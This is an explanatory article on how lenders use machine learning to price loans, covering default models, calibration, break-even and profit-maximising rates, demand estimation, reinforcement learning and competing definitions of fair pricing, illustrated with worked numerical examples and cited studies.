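# Automated loan pricing with machine learning: fairness, transparency and applicants' privacy

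## What is a loan-pricing system, and what does it know about an applicant?

A loan-pricing system is software that a bank or online lender uses to set the interest rate on each loan it offers. Until the 1990s, most consumer lenders charged roughly one rate per product and turned away anyone who looked too risky for it. Credit scores and cheap computing then let them vary the rate by applicant, which is now common for personal loans, car loans and credit cards in the United States and the United Kingdom. The software uses facts about the applicant to estimate how likely they are to repay, and returns a rate, often within seconds. Some lenders use machine learning for part of this work, fitting a model to the records of past borrowers and applying it to new ones instead of using rules written by an analyst. Two people who want the same loan can therefore get different rates for reasons that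 neither can see, and the lender needs a good deal of personal information to tell them apart.

### Approval, then price

Suppose a nurse applies online to borrow $10,000 over three years. The lender checks her identity, fetches her credit report and works out whether her income covers the repayments. A model then estimates a 5% chance that she will fail to repay. The lender refuses anyone above 12% without offering a rate, so she passes. This decision whether to lend is called underwriting. The lender then sets her interest rate, which is called pricing. It charges her perhaps 11% a year, and 17% for another applicant with an estimated 10% chance of failing to repay. The figures are invented, but the sequence is the usual one.

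In practice, underwriting and pricing depend on each other. Both usually draw on the same estimate, so a mistake in it can lead a lender to refuse one applicant and charge another a few hundred dollars too much in interest. The cut-off also depends on the price, because a lender that can charge 30% can accept people whom a lender with a 15% ceiling has to refuse. Only accepted applicants get a rate, so records of what borrowers pay leave out everyone the lender refused. Many online lenders show a provisional rate before the full application, after a light credit check that other lenders cannot see. The price then seems to come first, though the lender has already done a rough round of underwriting.

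### What the rate has to cover

A lender that wants to stay in business has to recover five things from the interest it charges.

| Part of the rate | What it pays for | How far it varies between applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Funding cost | Interest the lender itself pays on deposits, bonds or credit lines | With the length of the loan, hardly with the person |
| Expected loss | The money that defaults will cost on average | Strongly |
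| Running costs | Staff, software, credit reports, billing, debt collection | Little per loan, so small loans carry a heavier share |
| Cost of capital | The return that owners require on the money they put at risk | Somewhat, since riskier loans tie up more of it |
| Margin | Profit above everything else | Depends on how the lender sets prices |

Expected loss is the part for which the lender most needs to know something about the applicant. It is the probability of default multiplied by the loss given default. The probability of default is the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a stated period, such as a year or the life of the loan; lenders commonly treat a borrower who is 90 days behind as in default. The loss given default is the share of the loan that the lender loses in a default, after recovering what it can. If the nurse's 5% probability of default covers the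 whole loan, and the lender would lose 70 cents of every dollar she still owed, it expects to lose 3.5 cents per dollar outstanding. A mortgage lender can sell the house, so its loss given default is much lower, and the same borrower can pay a far lower rate on a mortgage than on a personal loan. Converting these estimates into a yearly rate takes several more steps, because borrowers repay in instalments and default at different times.

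Expected loss is an average, and in a recession losses run well above it. The lender's capital, which is its owners' money, absorbs the excess, and the owners want a return for taking that risk. Running costs explain much of what looks like harsh pricing on small loans. If a loan costs $200 to process, that is 2% of a $10,000 loan and 20% of a $1,000 one, whoever the borrower is.

### Rate tables, risk-based pricing and price optimisation

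A lender with a published rate table sets its rates by features of the loan, such as its size, its length or the borrower's deposit. Everyone it accepts in a given row pays the same rate, which applicants can look up before applying. Much of the UK mortgage market works this way, with rates that fall in steps as the deposit grows.

Risk-based pricing means charging more to applicants who are judged less likely to repay, as with the nurse's 11% and the other applicant's 17%. Risk-based prices can still come from a published table that anyone can read. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy a large part of all US mortgages, publish grids of fees that depend on the borrower's credit score and on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

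Under price optimisation, the lender adds a margin that depends on how likely the applicant is to accept a higher rate. Suppose two applicants have the same probability of default, and each would cost the lender 9% to serve. One arrived through a comparison website and has four other quotes open; the other has banked with the lender for twenty years and has never looked elsewhere. The lender offers 10% to the first and 13% to the second. To do this, it needs a second model that estimates the bid-response function, which is the probability that a given applicant accepts a loan at each rate. It fits this model to records of which past offers people accepted or declined, not to repayment records. The lender could defend a risk-based difference by pointing to expected losses, but it can justify the loyal customer's extra three points only on commercial grounds.

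### From the scorecard to machine learning

Lenders have traditionally estimated the risk of default with a scorecard. An analyst picks perhaps ten or twenty attributes, divides each into bands and gives each band a number of points, usually with a statistical method called logistic regression. The applicant's points add up to a score, which corresponds to a probability of default. Each attribute counts on its own. If applicants lose 40 points for using more than 80% of their card limits, a student with one new card and a surgeon with a thirty-year credit record both lose 40.

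Machine learning lets a model take in hundreds of attributes and find interactions, where the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. High card use, for example, may be a bad sign in someone whose income has just dropped and nearly meaningless in someone who clears the balance every month. Analysts could always write such exceptions into a scorecard by hand, and some built separate scorecards for separate groups of customers, but they had to think of each exception themselves. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review by a team from a university, the lender Discover and several software and consulting firms, gives the automatic discovery of interactions and nonlinear effects as the reason lenders expect faster and more accurate decisions.

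Lenders favour models built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants through yes-or-no splits (income above a threshold, any missed payment in the past year) and assigns an estimate to each resulting group. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their outputs together. A split on card use can sit underneath a split on income, so the effect of card use can depend on income. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms across banking, insurance and investment. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) summarised workshops that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held with 13 of them. The banks mainly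 used models built from decision trees for credit scoring. None let a model keep learning once it was in use, so the model that scores an applicant stays fixed until the bank replaces it. The banks reported better accuracy and lower default rates, although they found it hard to put a monetary value on the gains.

### What the system holds on an applicant

Lenders draw on five kinds of information, and they use some far more than others.

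| Kind of data | Examples | Use in setting rates |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Income, job status, housing costs, amount and purpose of the loan | Universal |
| Credit report | Missed payments, balances against limits, age of accounts, recent applications | Close to universal for consumer loans in the US and UK |
| Bank-account transactions | Salary deposits, rent, overdrafts, regular bills | Common where the lender already holds the account, spreading elsewhere with the applicant's consent |
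| Device and behaviour | Phone model, email provider, time of day, speed of typing | Common in fraud checks, rare in the rate itself |
| Education or employer | Degree, university, job history | Rare; the US lending platform Upstart is the best-known user |

The lender's software converts most of these data into attributes before they go into a model. Examples are the number of days with a negative balance in the past three months and the gap between the highest and lowest monthly income. A year of bank transactions can yield hundreds of such attributes, so a model can have several hundred inputs even when the applicant filled in only a dozen boxes.

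Most of what a loan-pricing system knows about an applicant comes from their credit report, if they have one. *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests financial technology, estimated that more than 50 million American adults lack enough credit history for the most widely used scores. A lender must refuse these applicants, charge them more because it knows less about them, or use other data. Bank transactions are the obvious choice, since they show directly whether money comes in regularly and bills are paid on time. They also show much else, including where a person shops, worships and seeks medical treatment. Device data and university names are less closely connected to repayment, so lenders that use them attract more suspicion.

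A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as race or sex, that the law bars lenders from using against an applicant. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 also names colour, religion, national origin, marital status and age, among others. A proxy is a permitted attribute that partly stands in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for race. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, whether in a loan's price or its approval. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more without sufficient justification. US regulators have moved since 2025 to curtail disparate impact as a ground of liability. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that, outside mortgage lending, US lenders may not collect an applicant's race or ethnicity. The pricing system for a personal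 loan therefore normally has no field for either, though it may hold many proxies.

### How many lenders price this way

The surveys that European supervisors published in 2025 and 2026 do not separate pricing from approval, so they do not show how common machine-learning pricing is. Their figures for credit scoring are an uncertain guide. Where a lender prices by risk, a machine-learning score will usually affect the rate as well as the decision to lend. But the figures also include banks that score with machine learning and then set everyone's rate from a table, and they leave out banks that keep an old scorecard but use machine learning to optimise their margins.

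The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and the rest were testing or discussing it. The factsheet lists credit scoring among the uses, but not pricing. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered in the spring, listed nineteen possible uses of AI. Several concern credit, including creditworthiness assessment, customer segmentation and regulatory credit-risk modelling, but none is setting rates. The EBA asked which techniques banks use, who supplies them and where they run, but not which applicant data go in, so describing a kind of data as "common" or "rare" relies on general industry practice, not a count.

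Far fewer large banks use AI for credit scoring than use AI at all. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) used it for credit scoring, and those ten made up about 67% of all the large supervised banks that reported having it in production for that purpose, which implies a total of roughly fifteen. Since 110 large banks supplied data for 2024, the share would be about one in seven, compared with the 92% that use AI for something. The same calculation gives nearly forty banks for fraud detection. At most of the workshop banks, the credit model advised a human who made the decision. Small retail loans were the main exception, since banks often automate those from end to end. Singh and colleagues come closest to discussing price when they list, among the benefits that banks claimed, a greater ability to tailor offers to individuals. An offer includes an amount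 and a length as well as a rate, so this only hints at individual pricing.

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers, published their latest survey of AI use in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the regulators warned that the two samples differ. It gives no figure for credit decisions or loan pricing, but it suggests that firms are cautious about handing decisions to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as approving customer outcomes. This finding is more relevant to loan approval than to pricing. In a 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England described credit risk assessment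 as one of the "edge cases" into which adoption was only now moving.

For the United States, the nearest evidence is older and again concerns approval. FinRegLab wrote in 2021 that machine-learning models were effectively deciding the applications of tens of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week. Worldwide, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of firms were piloting or already using AI for credit risk modelling. The one recent survey with an entry for pricing, PwC's *At the edge of the known* (2026), asked European banks about the benefits they expected from better credit-risk technology rather than their current practice. More accurate pricing was the main expected benefit in 7% of answers, while 22% named less manual work and lower operational risk.

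## How does a model turn an applicant's attributes into an interest rate?

Lenders that price loans with models mostly follow the same steps, whatever techniques they use. They fit a model to past repayments and use it to estimate the applicant's probability of default. After checking the estimates against real default rates, they calculate the break-even rate, the interest rate at which the lender expects neither profit nor loss. Under risk-based pricing, the lender adds a standard margin to this rate. Under price optimisation, the lender also estimates how the applicant would respond to different rates and picks the one with the highest expected profit. Caps and rules then adjust the result before the lender gives the applicant a quote.

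An invented loan of $10,000, due in a single payment after one year, illustrates the arithmetic. Funding and running costs come to 5% of the loan. If the borrower defaults, the lender gets no interest and recovers 40% of the principal.

### Two sets of records

The default model is trained on repayment records, which cover only customers who took a loan, and the bid-response function is trained on records of offers, which cover all approved applicants. Amaral, Kolsarici and Nediak (2023), in *The impact of discriminatory pricing based on customer risk*, studied a North American car lender that received 68,163 applications between June and December 2015. It approved 45,782 of them, and 26,509 customers took the loan. The lender could therefore observe repayment for 39% of its applicants, responses to an offer for 67%, and neither for the 33% it did not approve.

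The default model has to score everyone who applies, but it has the least repayment data on people like those the lender refused as too risky. Some lenders fill this gap by assigning refused applicants an estimated outcome, a practice known as reject inference. Repayment records are also out of date, because a lender has to wait a year to find out which one-year loans default. The borrowers in its newest complete records therefore took out their loans in a different economy, perhaps at quite different rates.

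### Estimating the probability of default

Logistic regression multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Suppose a lender has fitted

z = −3 + 1.5 × (share of card limits used) + 0.8 × (1 if the applicant missed a payment last year) − 0.02 × (income in thousands of dollars).

An applicant who uses 30% of their card limits, has missed no payments and earns $67,000 gets z = −3.89, which gives a 2% probability of default. Another who uses 90%, has missed a payment and earns $80,000 gets z = −2.45, or a probability of about 8%. In this formula, a missed payment multiplies the odds of default by 2.2 for every applicant.

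Gradient boosting keeps the last step, but z is now the sum of the trees' outputs. One tree might add 1.1 for a missed payment when income is below $40,000 and 0.2 when it is above. How much this improves predictions depends on how far the relationship between attributes and default departs from a straight line. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) describes a tree-based model in which default hardly varied with the ratio of debt to income below 20% or above 50%, and rose steadily in between. Default also rose with the age of the loan for about three years and then levelled off. An analyst could capture both patterns in a scorecard by choosing the right bands. In the same model, the borrower's credit score mattered less on mortgages with a high interest rate relative to the market, an interaction that is easier to miss.

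### Calibration

A model can rank applicants correctly by risk and still get every probability of default wrong. This may do little harm in approval decisions, because the lender can move its cut-off, but it matters a great deal in pricing, because the lender calculates the rate directly from the probability. If a model's estimates were all double the true probabilities, the lender would calculate a break-even rate of 17.38% on the invented loan, instead of 10.65%, for an applicant with a true 8% probability of default. If the model underestimates risk, the lender loses money, about $133 per loan when it charges the break-even rate for a 2% risk and 4% of those borrowers default.

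To check calibration, analysts group held-out loans by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with the share that defaulted. If the two differ, they fit a simple curve that converts the model's raw output into the observed default frequency. This correction often matters for boosted trees and for any model trained on a sample with extra defaulters. It also becomes less accurate over time. In a recession, the model may still rank applicants reasonably well by risk while default rates rise for all of them.

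### The break-even rate

Let p be the probability of default and r the interest rate. For each dollar lent, the lender expects 1 + r from the share of borrowers who repay and 40 cents from the share who do not, and it has to cover $1.05:

(1 − p)(1 + r) + 0.4p = 1.05

Solving for the rate gives r = (0.05 + 0.6p)/(1 − p). The break-even rate is 6.33% when p = 2% and 10.65% when p = 8%. Of the 4.3-point difference, 3.6 points cover the extra principal the lender loses. The rest arises because fewer borrowers are left to pay interest.

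On a loan repaid in instalments, the loss also depends on when the borrower defaults. The nurse who borrowed $10,000 over three years at 11% would pay $327 a month. If she stopped after six payments, she would still owe about $8,550, but after thirty she would owe only about $1,900. Phillips (2013), in *Optimizing Prices for Consumer Credit*, accounts for this by estimating a probability of default for every month, multiplying each payment by the chance that the borrower is still paying, subtracting the lender's funding payments and discounting the total to the present. Many lenders use a simpler method, subtracting the expected loss from the interest margin over the life of the loan.

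Phillips gives the usual formula for risk-based pricing as the cost of capital, plus a standard margin, plus an allowance for the expected losses of the applicant's risk band. Most lenders use only five to ten bands. Applicants in the same band who want the same loan pay the same rate.

### The rate that earns the most

Suppose applicants A and B both have a 2% probability of default, and therefore a break-even rate of 6.33%. Each accepts an offer at rate r with probability 1/(1 + exp(b(r − 0.08))), where b measures sensitivity to price and is 100 for A and 50 for B. Both accept half the time at 8%, but A's probability of accepting falls faster as the rate rises above 8%.

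| Rate offered | Profit if accepted | A accepts | Expected profit from A | B accepts | Expected profit from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $66 | 73% | $48 | 62% | $41 |
| 8% | $164 | 50% | $82 | 50% | $82 |
| 8.17% | $181 | 46% | $83 | 48% | $86 |
| 9% | $262 | 27% | $70 | 38% | $99 |
| 9.35% | $296 | 21% | $61 | 34% | $100 |
| 10% | $360 | 12% | $43 | 27% | $97 |

Expected profit is highest at about 8.17% for A and 9.35% for B. A slightly higher rate earns more from everyone who still accepts but loses the whole margin on those who now decline. At the most profitable rate these effects cancel, which for this curve happens when the margin over break-even equals 1/(b(1 − a)), where a is the probability of acceptance at that rate. The margin is 1.84 points for A and 3.02 for B. B pays $118 more over the year, and none of the difference is due to risk. Whether such a gap amounts to discrimination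 depends on who the people like B are.

Phillips proves that under fairly mild conditions the profit curve has a single peak, so software can find it by adjusting the rate in whichever direction raises profit until profit stops rising. S-shaped bid-response functions like these are the standard assumption. *A simulation model for risk and pricing competition* reproduces the shape by simulating a market in which borrowers look for low rates among lenders that price by risk. Lenders' rates can differ widely. In October 2012, Phillips found British lenders advertising the same £5,000 three-year loan, to the same 55-year-old with good credit, at rates from 6.8% to 20.9%.

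Phillips founded Nomis Solutions, which sells price-optimisation software to lenders, and so is not a neutral party. The paper nonetheless openly acknowledges that profit-maximising prices may exploit customers' mistakes, and that regulators have no settled view of which pricing is acceptable.

### Caps, rules and the quoted rate

Lenders rarely quote the optimiser's rate unchanged. Usury laws cap rates in some places. Lenders also limit how far a price may move from the previous one, partly for stability and partly because their demand estimates are reliable only near rates they have already charged. Other rules ensure that, for the same loan, a safer borrower never pays more than a riskier one and an online customer never pays more than a branch customer.

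A cap on rates can cost the lender little. If rates were capped at 9%, B would save $35 in interest and the lender would lose about $1 in expected profit, because B's profit curve is nearly flat around its peak. Raising lending volume to meet a target also costs little at first. With a hundred applicants like A and a hundred like B, the profit-maximising rates produce about 80 loans. The most profitable way to make 90 is to cut A's rate to about 7.90% and B's to about 9.01%, which reduces expected profit by 1.5%. Pricing software plots the highest profit available at each volume, and managers choose a point on that curve.

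Staff may then change the rate again. Phillips cites a 2012 survey by the consultancy Oliver Wyman in which major European banks allowed local discretion on more than half of unsecured loans and more than 70% of secured ones. In Canada, lenders made or renewed over 80% of mortgages at rates that differed from the list price.

### Why acceptance is hard to learn from past loans

A lender that had only ever offered 8% would see A and B behave identically. To tell them apart, it needs to see similar applicants offered different rates, but its own pricing rules limit this variation. If the price list assigns 8% to everyone in a band, the lender has no data on how those people would respond to 7% or 9%. Each applicant also gets one offer, or at most a few, so the lender never observes how the same person would have responded to another rate.

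Staff discretion adds variation in rates, but that variation is misleading. Suppose a car dealer quotes a high rate to a customer who seems desperate for the car and offers a discount to one who hesitates. The eager customer accepts, and the hesitant one may still leave. High rates then go with acceptance in the records, and a model fitted to them will wrongly estimate that customers hardly respond to price. Economists call this endogeneity, where something outside the data influences both the rate and the response.

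Amaral and colleagues measured how much this mattered for their car lender. They predicted each customer's rate from the recorded attributes and the average rate on similar loans that month, then added the difference between the actual and predicted rates to the acceptance model as an input. That difference partly reflects what the dealer saw in the customer. With it included, the estimated sensitivity to price nearly tripled. Phillips, Simsek and van Ryzin (2017), in *The Effects of Field Price Discretion on Credit Pricing and Risk*, found the same kind of bias in loans sold through dealers but not in loans sold online, where no salesperson set the rate.

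Even without hidden information, a pricing rule that steers some customers towards high rates and others towards low ones leaves few records of how each group responds to other rates. Bockel-Rickermann, Verboven and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing*, tested how well different methods cope with this selection bias. They treated the rate as a treatment that can take any value, like the dose of a drug, and acceptance as its effect. They started from more than 12,000 real mortgage offers by a Belgian bank, with 13 variables on each customer and loan, and replaced the rates and the customers' decisions with simulated ones. Because they had written the true bid-response functions, they could check each method's estimates against them, which is impossible with real customers.

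The researchers varied the strength of the bias from none, where rates did not depend on the customer, to a level at which customers with similar attributes nearly always got similar rates. They also ran each test on the bank's actual offered rates. The true acceptance curve was a single smooth S-curve in one version and fell in two steps in the other.

Logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a plain neural network were the three conventional methods. Three others came from causal machine learning. The Hirano–Imbens estimator models which rate a customer was likely to get, then adjusts for that likelihood. DRNet is a neural network with a separate output for each band of rates, and VCNet is a neural network whose weights change smoothly with the rate. The seventh method was a baseline that treated the bank's old rates as the best ones. The table gives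 the average squared error in the estimated bid-response function for the other six, so lower is better.

| Method | S-curve, no bias | S-curve, strongest bias | Two steps, no bias | Two steps, strongest bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.155 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.196 |
| Neural network | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.147 |
| Hirano–Imbens | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.087 | 0.157 |
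| DRNet | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.109 |
| VCNet | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.099 | 0.178 |

The random forest deteriorated most, with its error roughly doubling in both settings. The case for causal methods is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On the smooth curve, the plain neural network beat all three causal methods at every level of bias. DRNet came out ahead only on the two-step curve, and only when the bias was more than slight. On that curve, with the bank's real rates, the root-mean-square error in DRNet's choice of best rate was about 37% of the range between the lowest and highest rates, compared with 57% for the random forest. Neither is accurate enough to set prices with much confidence.

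The usual test did not reveal the problem, which should worry lenders more. Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted customers' decisions at the rates they had been offered. Under the strongest bias on the smooth curve, the random forest came second of six on this test. A lender that validates its model on its own past offers could therefore pick one of the worst methods, set rates with it, and train the next model on the results. The experiment did not include gradient boosting, but that method's trees also have few records to learn from away from the usual rates. The experiment also assumed that the data contained everything relevant to the customer's decision. The errors would probably be larger with real customers, who may hold offers from other banks.

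Assigning rates at random would solve much of this. Some lenders have run randomised trials, although Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues call them infeasible in lending because of regulation, ethics and cost. DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021) used one such trial in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*. In early 2018, a large Chinese online lender offered a random half of about 11,000 approved applicants borrowing costs about 40% lower than usual. Raising the rate by 10 percentage points reduced the share of applicants who took the loan by 4.3 percentage points.

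An average like that is much easier to estimate than one person's curve. *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* (2024) applied a method for finding individual effects to a South African experiment in which 48,852 people received letters with randomised rates. Compared with a low rate, the two higher groups of rates changed loan returns by an average of 78 and 163 rand per person. The standard error for an individual was typically around 500 rand, so even with tens of thousands of random offers, the differences between people were mostly indistinguishable from noise.

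### Car loans repriced by an optimiser

The car lender that Amaral and colleagues studied let dealers choose the rate from a sheet of six options. These ranged from an average rate of 6.65% with a commission of $1,137 down to 3.98% with $109, and dealers chose the most expensive option 55% of the time. The researchers fitted three logistic models in sequence, for the dealer's choice of rate, the lender's approval and the customer's acceptance. They then used BFGS, a standard numerical optimisation algorithm, to search for the rate and commission in each of three risk tiers that would maximise the lender's expected profit. They used competitors' average rate and commission to represent the dealer's alternative.

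| Risk tier | Rate set by dealers | Optimised rate | Actual commission | Optimised commission | Applications approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 5.92% | 5.65% | 3.28% | 4.54% | 86% |
| 2 | 6.24% | 6.11% | 3.59% | 4.32% | 53% |
| 3 (highest risk) | 6.39% | 6.72% | 3.72% | 3.06% | 33% |

The optimiser slightly lowered rates for the two safer tiers and raised them for the riskiest, widening the gap between the top and bottom tiers from 0.47 to 1.07 percentage points. Estimated profit rose by 34%. In a popular account, *AI has the power to revolutionize lending*, Amaral (2024) puts the optimised gap at about £10 a month on a three-year loan of £20,000.

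The approval rates come from the existing system. Amaral thinks optimised pricing would very likely lead the lender to approve more risky borrowers, since it could charge them enough to cover the risk, but the study did not simulate new approvals. The popular account also refers to machine learning, whereas the paper recommends its approach partly because it uses traditional statistics that a lender can explain to regulators.

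The 34% is a model's estimate, and it reflects changes in commissions as well as rates. The profit formula assumes that raising a borrower's rate does not change their probability of default. Phillips and colleagues estimated that dealers' discretion raised profit by 10.6% at another car lender. The two results are compatible because Phillips and colleagues compared dealers with an ordinary price list, while Amaral and colleagues compared them with prices and commissions that an optimiser had tuned together. Neither study shows what would happen if a lender made the change.

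Much of the argument for charging riskier borrowers an extra margin depends on the belief that they are less sensitive to price. Phillips treats this as an established pattern. In the car-loan data, the difference is clear for the middle tier, but for the riskiest tier it is small and well within the margin of error. Using randomly assigned rates, DeFusco and colleagues found that Chinese borrowers with low and high credit scores were equally sensitive to price.

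### When a higher rate raises default

The break-even formula assumes that an applicant's probability of default doesn't depend on the interest rate, but it can. Phillips lists several reasons. Someone who expects to lose their job may accept a rate that others would refuse. Less experienced borrowers may both shop around less and manage money worse. Higher monthly payments are harder to keep up. And a lender that misjudges risk tends to win the borrowers whom better-informed competitors have priced correctly. *A simulation model for risk and pricing competition* found that lenders in a simulated market suffered from this kind of selection even when they all used the same pricing strategy and equally good credit scores.

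Raising the interest rate can increase the average risk among borrowers through selection alone, even if nobody's finances change. Suppose the lender cannot tell people like A from people like B, and that A's true probability of default is 1% and B's is 3%. At an interest rate of 8%, equal numbers from each group accept, and the average borrower has a 2% risk of default. At 10%, far more As than Bs decline, so Bs make up 69% of those who accept and the average risk rises to 2.4%.

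In the Chinese experiment, raising the interest rate by 10 points increased the share of lending written off by about one point, and the effect was stronger among borrowers with low credit scores. Karlan and Zinman (2009) point out that a result like this mixes two causes, the kind of people who accept a high rate and the effect of the rate on their repayment. *Observing Unobservables* (2007) describes their own experiment, which could separate the two. A South African lender mailed 58,000 offers with random rates and, at signing, randomly assigned a different rate to some of the people who accepted. Among borrowers with the same final rate, any difference in default by initial offer comes from who accepted. Among those who accepted the same offer, any difference by final rate comes from the burden of paying it.

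This effect lowers the lender's most profitable rate. If B's probability of default is 2% at a rate of 8%, and rises by a tenth of a percentage point for each point added to the rate, roughly the Chinese slope, the most profitable rate falls from 9.35% to 9.26%. If it rises by half a point, the most profitable rate is 8.77%. For risky applicants, the effect can rule out lending altogether. If an applicant has an 8% probability of default at 8% interest, and each further point on the rate adds a full point to that probability, the lender cannot break even on the invented loan at any rate. Its smallest expected loss is 1% of the amount lent, at a rate of 20%.

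### Reinforcement learning and other newer methods

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the highest long-run reward, suits these complications in principle because the price a lender sets today affects its future customers. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2022) describes how it would work for instalment loans. Each application is one step, in which the program observes the applicant's credit score, the loan and the competitors' rates, chooses an interest rate, and receives a reward equal to the probability of acceptance times the expected profit after defaults.

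Letting such a program learn on live customers would mean quoting many bad prices first, so Khraishi, who worked at the British bank NatWest, and Okhrati trained it only on past decisions. A program trained this way can overrate prices the lender has never tried. To counter this, they used conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers its estimates for rates unlike those in the records. They report that it learned an effective policy for car loans without any price experiments. The reward still includes a probability of acceptance, though, so estimating acceptance is still difficult. Khraishi and Okhrati make a similar complaint about two earlier studies of the same car loans, whose estimated revenue gains of 38% and 47% they say depended heavily on the demand behaviour assumed.

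The American bank Bank One adopted a similar model from 2003 that chose when to raise a cardholder's credit limit or cut their rate. Its designers estimated a gain of about 5% in annual profit, or $75 million. Recent work on reinforcement learning in lending has mostly addressed related decisions rather than individual borrowers' rates. *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (2025) concerns credit limits, and *From Rules to Rewards* (2025) sets the rates of a cryptocurrency lending pool, where every borrower pays the same rate.

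Other new work tries to learn demand from fewer or worse data. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) uses experiments at a handful of prices to estimate the best price for each customer, which may fall between the prices tested. In insurance, which has a similar problem, *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses records made under an old pricing rule to estimate what a new one would earn. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (2025) uses information from other markets to set prices in one where the lender has little data. *SALE* (2026) deals with customers who misreport their attributes to get a better price. Some versions of demand learning protect individual applicants' data.

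There is little evidence that these methods work on loans. Both *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing* and *SALE* used the same public file of about 208,000 applications made to an American online car lender from 2002 to 2004. The file records each customer's response only to the rate they were offered, so *SALE*, following earlier studies, simulated the responses. Lenders with live customers have better data but publish less. In an excerpt from a book on retail banking, Phillips mentions a British lender that uses an algorithm to price each approved application in real time, and Canadian software that recommends a range of mortgage rates for every quote.

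## How can a loan price discriminate if the model is never told race or sex?

Applicant B in the invented example pays $118 a year more than applicant A, although both have a 2% probability of default. The calculation uses no protected characteristic. But if most of the people who respond to prices as B does are women, women will pay more on average, and the lender may never notice. Setting margins by how applicants respond to prices is one of five ways a gap between groups can arise. The other four are that permitted attributes can stand in for protected ones, lenders can hold poor data on some applicants, their models learn only from people who got loans, and a high rate can itself cause default. Whether a gap is unfair depends on the definition of a fair price, and people use different ones.

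### Five tests of a fair price

The simplest fairness test requires that two applicants with identical recorded attributes get the same rate, whatever their race or sex. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, write this as p(x, a) = p(x, b), where x is the attributes and a and b are two groups. A model that never receives race or sex always passes this test.

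"Same risk, same price" is a stricter standard than charging people with identical records the same price, because such people can still differ in risk. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, apply it to profits, reasoning that a lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same return on loans to each group. Nobody can observe one person's true risk, so any such test needs a measurable substitute. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defends one for insurance called sufficiency, which requires that people who pay the same premium cost the insurer the same on average, regardless of group. For loans, this means that borrowers who pay the same rate should default equally often in every group.

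The remaining tests compare groups as a whole. One requires equal average prices. Another requires equal access, meaning that the same share of each group takes the loan at the offered price. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) measures this by the share of each group that opts out of the market. The last requires equally accurate estimates for each group. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) applies this test to bid-response functions, which estimate how likely applicants are to accept a given price. If a lender predicts one group's responses to price badly, it may set worse prices for that group even when it follows the same pricing rule for everyone.

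### Why one price cannot pass them all

Suppose 100 people in Group X and 100 in Group Y apply for the hypothetical $10,000 loan. In X, 80 applicants have a 2% probability of default and 20 have an 8% probability. In Y, 50 have a 2% probability and 50 have an 8% probability. The lender knows each applicant's probability exactly, and everyone responds to price as applicant A does. The lender can charge each person their own break-even rate, charge everyone a single rate that breaks even overall, or start from the individual break-even rates, then raise X's rates and lower Y's by 0.65 points so that the two groups' averages match.

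| Pricing rule | Rate at 2% risk | Rate at 8% risk | Average rate offered | Share who accept | Lender's profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even rate for each person | 6.33% in both groups | 10.65% in both groups | X 7.19%, Y 8.49% | X 69%, Y 45% | $0 in both groups |
| One rate for everyone | 7.78% in both groups | 7.78% in both groups | 7.78% in both groups | 56% in both groups | X +$61, Y −$61 |
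| Break-even rate, shifted by group | X 6.98%, Y 5.68% | X 11.30%, Y 10.00% | 7.84% in both groups | X 60%, Y 51% | X +$64, Y −$63 |

Individual break-even rates satisfy "same risk, same price" but leave a gap of 1.3 points between the groups' average rates and a larger gap in access. The single rate removes both gaps, but safe applicants pay 1.45 points above their break-even rate, and an auditor who compared profits would conclude that the lender was overcharging Group X. A competitor that priced by risk could also take the safe borrowers away. The group shift equalises average rates, but it charges two people with the same 2% risk rates that differ by 1.3 points because of their group, and it still leaves access unequal.

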